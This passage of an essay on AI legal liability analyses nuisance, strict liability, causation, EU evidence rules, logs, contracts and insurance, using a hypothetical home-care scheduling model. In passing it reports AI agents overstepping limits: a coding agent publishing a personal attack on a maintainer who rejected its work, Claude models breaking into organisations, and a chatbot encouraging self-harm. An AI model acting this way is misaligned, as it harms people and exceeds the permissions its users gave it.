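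Public nuisance law traditionally dealt with blocked roads and polluted rivers. Florida's complaint defines a nuisance as an "annoyance to the community" or harm to public health. The claim appeals to governments because a court can order the defendant to remove the problem and pay for its effects on the community. But Florida bases its nuisance claim on its nine other claims, so little of it would remain if OpenAI defeated those.

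Courts disagree about whether selling a lawful product can be a nuisance. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning in part that nuisance law was not meant to regulate products. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against paint companies, but because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing of the danger. That kind of nuisance claim requires as much proof of knowledge as many ordinary claims. California's November suit against OpenAI instead links nuisance to dangerous activities, so it may become an early test of an idea close to Weil's.

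### Taking care and stopping altogether

Strict liability would change the home-care agency's behaviour in a way that negligence would not. Before paying $20,000 for reviews, the agency saves $30,000 a year by using the model. The 30 errors that a nurse would miss cost clients $15,000. Suppose that every client with a valid claim sues and wins:

| The agency's choice | Saving | Pays under negligence | Net result | Pays under strict liability | Net result |
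|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model without reviews | $30,000 | $105,000 | −$75,000 | $120,000 | −$90,000 |
| Use the model with reviews | $10,000 | $0 | +$10,000 | $15,000 | −$5,000 |
| Stop using the model | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under either rule, the agency would be foolish to skip the nurse. Under negligence, a careful agency owes nothing for the remaining 30 errors, so it keeps using a model that costs its clients $5,000 a year more than it saves. Under strict liability, it has to pay for those errors too, so it stops using the model. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) makes the general point that negligence encourages companies to carry on an activity carefully, while strict liability also makes them consider how much of it to do.

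Strict liability does not stop every imperfect system. If the model saved $25,000 after the cost of reviews, the agency would pay its clients $15,000, keep $10,000 and continue using the model. Under negligence, the 30 clients would receive nothing.

The calculation assumes that removing the model would remove the errors. If the agency went back to nurses who wrongly cut the hours of 40 clients a year, the harm would rise to $20,000. Strict liability for software errors but not for nurses' errors could therefore push the agency towards the worse method. This is a good reason to apply the same rule to both, or to charge the agency only for errors beyond those that nurses would make.

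### Small companies, useful systems and lost money

Liability deters a company only if the company can pay the damages. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets releases an agent that has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, but the start-up can lose no more than its $1 million in assets, so its expected loss is only $10,000. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on safety. Compulsory insurance, which Weil supports, would help because an insurer would charge risky companies more. But compulsory insurance cannot work for the kind of uninsurable catastrophe that Anthropic warned investors about.

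Blycha and colleagues regard strict liability for whoever deploys an AI agent as an open legal question, and warn that companies will avoid agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk. They propose registering each agent to an identified person or company. Registration would make it easier to find someone to sue, but it would not make a large loss easier to insure.

Strict liability can also lead companies to stop using systems that do more good than harm, because they pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose the home-care model also gets help to new clients faster, which is worth $8,000 a year to them. The total benefit would be $18,000 against $15,000 of harm, but the agency would still lose $5,000 and stop using the model. It could avoid this by charging for the faster service, but a public programme with fixed fees could not, so the problem is probably most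 serious in health and social care.

The table's strict liability figures are also hypothetical, because no general rule of strict liability covers the clients' loss. US product law generally excludes purely financial loss, and the rule on abnormally dangerous activities covers only physical harm. The EU directive has a similar limit. A client who spent $500 on a replacement carer has no product claim in either system, even if the model was plainly defective, and neither does someone whose reputation suffers. Product law would therefore do little for the software maintainer Yao describes, who rejected a coding agent's work in February 2026 and then became the target of a personal attack the agent published.

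A client who fell because no carer came is in a better position. Under the directive she could sue the vendor, as the software's manufacturer, without proving that it was careless. That would help any of the 30 whose errors a nurse would have missed, if they were injured. In the United States she would first have to persuade a judge that the model was a product, and then usually prove that a better design was possible. The agency provides a service, not a product, so her claim against it would still depend on negligence or a broken promise.

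### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both wider and narrower liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. It would let injured people and state or federal attorneys general sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it would cover losses that product law normally excludes, like those of the home-care clients. Interest grew after the 2026 break-ins. At a hearing that September, senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking agents followed.

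The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead reduce developers' liability. If a doctor, lawyer or other professional used an AI tool and it made a mistake, the developer would be immune from civil suits, provided it had published specified information about the model. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A patient could still sue her doctor for relying on the tool carelessly, but to hold the developer liable she would need evidence of its state of mind. The best argument for the bill is that a trained professional can check the output. That argument is weakest where a developer knows more than any doctor could about how its model fails.

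Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Other proposals would limit the states instead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. Goldman noted that whether the ban affected suits like Garcia's would depend on its final wording. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot override state tort law by itself. States can therefore still write their own rules, and EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a proposal that would make chatbot providers strictly liable.

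## What must still be proved: cause, records and the responsible company

A claimant who doesn't have to prove intent must still show that the company's breach, or a defect in its product, caused her loss, and the company usually holds the records she needs to prove it. If different companies built, sold and used the system, each can blame another.

### Proving cause with statistics

In the home-care case, a nurse's review would have reversed 210 of the 400 cuts. Suppose a client knows nothing about her own cut except that nobody reviewed it. There is a 52.5% chance that a review would have restored her hours, which is better than even, so on the numbers alone she has proved cause. So have the other 399 clients, including the 160 whose cuts were correct. If reviews would have reversed only 180 cuts, the chance would be 45% and every client would lose, although the agency's failure would have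 harmed 180 of them.

Judges distrust claims that rest on numbers alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a woman in Massachusetts said that a bus had forced her into a parked car. Only one company had a franchise to run buses on that street, but the state's highest court held that favourable odds alone did not prove the bus belonged to that company.

The client can usually make a stronger case with evidence that the model was wrong about her than with its overall error rate. If a doctor finds that she needed the hours she lost, she is one of the 240 clients with wrong cuts, and the chance that a nurse would have caught the error rises to 210 in 240, or 87.5%. Even if a nurse would have caught only 180 of the errors, the chance would be 75%. She could strengthen her case further by having an independent nurse review her file as it stood on the day of the cut.

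### Paying for a lost chance

Some courts avoid all-or-nothing results by treating the lost chance itself as the injury. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor had failed to test a patient who later died of stomach cancer. The jury found that proper care would have given him a 37.5% chance of survival, and Massachusetts's highest court upheld an award of 37.5% of the full damages for his death. The House of Lords rejected this approach by three votes to two in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a late diagnosis had reduced a man's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%.

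Suppose each home-care client claims $500. The agency's bill depends heavily on the rule:

| How the court treats cause | If a review would reverse 180 cuts | If a review would reverse 210 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that a review would have prevented | $90,000 | $105,000 |
| Better than even, using statistics alone | $0 | $200,000 |
| Better than even, for clients who show their cut was wrong | $120,000 | $120,000 |
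| Payment in proportion to the chance | $90,000 | $105,000 |

Proportional payment would charge the agency the correct total but give every client the wrong amount. With 210 reversals, all 400 clients would receive $262.50 each, although the missing review cost 210 of them $500 and the rest nothing. Paying $437.50 to each of the 240 clients who can show an error would bring awards closer to actual losses and keep the total at $105,000. Courts that compensate for lost chances usually make proportional awards only when the defendant is at most 50% likely to have caused the loss, and award full damages otherwise, so defendants as a group pay for more harm than they cause.

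Most US states that accept the doctrine limit it to medical negligence, so home-care clients probably couldn't use it in a negligence claim. In an older contract case, *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a theatre manager promised the 50 finalists of a beauty contest a chance at 12 acting jobs, then failed to give one of them a fair opportunity to attend the selection. Nobody could say whether she would have won, but the English Court of Appeal upheld an award of £100. The agency's promise of a nurse's review was similar, because it offered clients another person's judgment. But nobody could rerun the contest, whereas a nurse can still review the old files, so a judge might insist on that review as evidence.

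### The EU's rules on evidence

The EU's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), make defect and cause easier to prove for products released from 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has. The judge must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. The judge can also protect trade secrets and order a company to present technical material in an understandable form. This is a large change for countries such as Germany, where the parties to a lawsuit have traditionally had little right to see each other's documents.

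Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove defect, damage and cause, but requires judges to presume defect or cause in five situations:

| What has happened | What the judge presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect |
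| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Cause |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and defect or cause is likely | Defect, cause or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a home-care client in the EU fell when no carer was there, and she sues the vendor. She produces her old and new schedules, a doctor's report on the help she needed and the hospital's record of her fall. If the vendor withholds its test results, the judge must presume that the model was defective. A fall is a typical result of missing care, so the judge would probably also presume that the defect caused her fall. The vendor could rebut that by showing that she fell at 3 a.m., when her old schedule would not have provided a carer either.

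Even if the vendor discloses everything, the client may be unable to explain how the model reached its result. According to DataGuidance, the directive's preamble lets a court find that proof is excessively difficult without requiring the claimant to explain the AI system's specific characteristics. The client would still have to show that a defect was "likely". That standard would help her considerably in Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, but it might add little in Ireland, where civil claimants already need to show only that a fact is more likely than not.

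### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

These rules do not help clients who lost only money, because the product liability directive does not cover their loss. A second proposal, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), would have helped people who sued for negligence or other fault. The Commission reasoned that AI's opacity can make it too difficult or expensive for victims to identify the liable person and prove a claim.

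EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* sets out proposed rules under which a judge could have ordered a company to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk system. The judge could have done so even before a lawsuit if the company had refused the potential claimant's own request. If a defendant disobeyed such an order during a lawsuit, the judge would have presumed that it had broken the relevant duty of care. A claimant who established a relevant breach could also have relied on a presumption that the breach caused the system's output, if this was reasonably likely. She would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss.

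The presumption would have fit the missing nurse awkwardly, because the nurse would have checked each cut only after the model produced it. A client could have argued instead that reviews in January would have exposed the errors and led the agency to correct the model by February, and that skipping them therefore influenced the cuts made later in the year.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The proposal had already been struggling when US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris shortly before the announcement. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice to 6 October. The most important loss was probably disclosure before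 a lawsuit. Under the product liability directive, someone who only suspects that a model harmed her has to sue before she can demand the company's records.

### Missing logs

Much of the evidence about an AI system consists of logs, the records it makes of its inputs, outputs and actions. In the home-care case, the vendor might have a record of the data the model received and the hours it recommended, and the agency's scheduling software might show whether anyone opened a client's file, but the client has only a letter. A victim may not even know that something happened, as was the case for two of the organisations that Claude models broke into.

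The EU's rule on disclosure has a gap, because a company cannot disclose logs it has not kept. Someone claiming under the product liability directive has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but the AI Act will require a high-risk system's logs to be kept for a minimum of only six months. A deployer could therefore lawfully delete them long before her time to sue runs out.

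In US federal courts, a company must preserve electronic records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses them, a judge can order measures to make up for the loss. But the judge must find that the company intended to deprive the other side of the records before telling the jury to assume they were unfavourable. A claimant who sued for negligence to avoid proving intent might therefore still have to prove intent to get that instruction.

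Yao would remove that requirement. Missing or selective logs would count as evidence of a defective design, and judges could shift the burden of proof to the company that controlled the logging. This would stop companies from benefiting from poor records. But it could also encourage them to keep users' private conversations indefinitely, so a better rule would set a fixed retention period that matches the time limit for suing.

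### Contracts between the companies

Even with good records, a client may not know whether a wrong cut came from the vendor's model or from details the agency's staff mistyped. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had caused it. California's supreme court required the doctors and nurses in charge of him to explain what happened. Clients could ask courts to apply the same rule, but courts have rarely extended it beyond medical cases. With AI agents, a victim may not be able to identify any company. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical standards can show that an agent had authority to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it.

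Companies that build and use AI often divide the risk by contract. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another company for claims against it, and a liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to a year's fees. Suppose the agency pays its vendor $10,000 a year and their contract caps the vendor's liability at that amount. If the clients win $105,000 from the agency, the agency can recover at most $10,000 from the vendor. The cap does not limit an injured client's claim against the vendor, because she never agreed to it. An indemnity from the agency to the vendor would not stop her from suing the vendor either, but the vendor could then ask the agency to reimburse it.

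Under Anthropic's terms for schools, the company is not responsible for other companies' features that a school chooses to use through its service. That may defeat a claim by the school, but not necessarily one by a pupil who never accepted the terms. Customers who do accept them also have some protection. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's supreme court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient had given up his right to sue for negligence. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

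The rules on shared liability can matter more to her than any contract. Suppose she has $100,000 in damages and a jury finds the vendor 40% responsible and the agency 60%, but the agency is bankrupt. In a US state where each defendant pays only its own share, she would receive $40,000. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer's liability does not fall because someone else contributed to the harm, so the vendor would owe her the full $100,000.

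### Dividing liability by who planned the act

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, rejected the idea of AI agents that "break loose" by themselves. He suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable, but asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result that nobody foresaw.

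Yao's proposal answers that question by identifying who planned the harmful act. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's argument that people act together when their plans fit together and they adjust to each other.

| Who planned the act | Example | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| A person controlled each step | Using a calculator | Ordinary product and warning rules apply |
| A person set the goal and the agent chose the means | The Davos sponsorship | Usually the developer or deployer, unless the user approved the means |
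| The AI advised and a person acted | The lawyers' invented citations | The person, unless the system hid its uncertainty |
| The agent replaced the goal | A companion chatbot that encourages self-harm | The developer, without proof of fault |

A judge would put four questions to the log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
3. Was the act within the agent's permissions?
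4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible payment, without asking?

The questions apply to each harmful step, so different companies could be responsible for different parts of one incident. A user who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode might be more to blame, but Yao would not treat that choice as permission to publish invented accusations about someone else.

The proposal borrows from the law on human workers. Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for how the contractor does the job, and an employer is not liable when an employee abandons her work for her own purposes. These rules are a good reason to release the user from liability but a weaker reason to make the developer pay, because in the human cases the victim can still sue the worker. Since an AI deployment has no worker to sue, Yao has to bring in product liability, and US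 judges still disagree about whether software is a product.

Yao's framework is most useful when the developer and user are different parties and the agent took many steps. In such a case, as in the dispute over who "accessed" Amazon, the judge would need a record of which computer did what. The framework adds less in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was both developer and user, and in the home-care case, which has no long chain of steps. There, the model recommended hours and the agency acted on them without checking, so most of the blame would fall on the agency. Some would fall on the vendor if it had concealed how unreliable the recommendations were. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may get used to approving whatever an agent asks.

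### Insurers' exclusions and warnings to investors

A judgment is worth little if the defendant cannot pay it, and many companies rely on liability insurance to do so. Some insurers are excluding AI from that cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for almost any kind of AI. Verisk's exclusions might not affect the home-care agency, whose model predicts hours, not text, but Berkley's probably would. Other insurers see a new market for AI cover. Yao cites HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, which announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026.

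An insurance exclusion may leave the agency unable to pay its clients, though it still owes them the same amount. Proof of intent can have the same effect, because standard liability policies exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, and California law forbids insurers from covering wilful acts. A client with evidence of both carelessness and deliberate wrongdoing may therefore collect more by proving only carelessness.

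In its IPO filing, Anthropic also warns investors of possible claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and breaches of consumer protection law, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) notes that the company's agents can have deep access to customers' systems and run for days at a time. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic also told investors it was unclear whether an agent's acts count as a product or a service, and when those acts legally bind whoever deployed it.

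Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. The length is poor evidence of how likely the risks are, because a company selling shares has good reason to list everything that might go wrong. The warning about liability caps is more informative because Anthropic already uses them in its contracts. The company said the caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do. Even an enforceable cap would apply only to customers who had agreed to it, and an organisation whose computers an agent breaks into usually hasn't.
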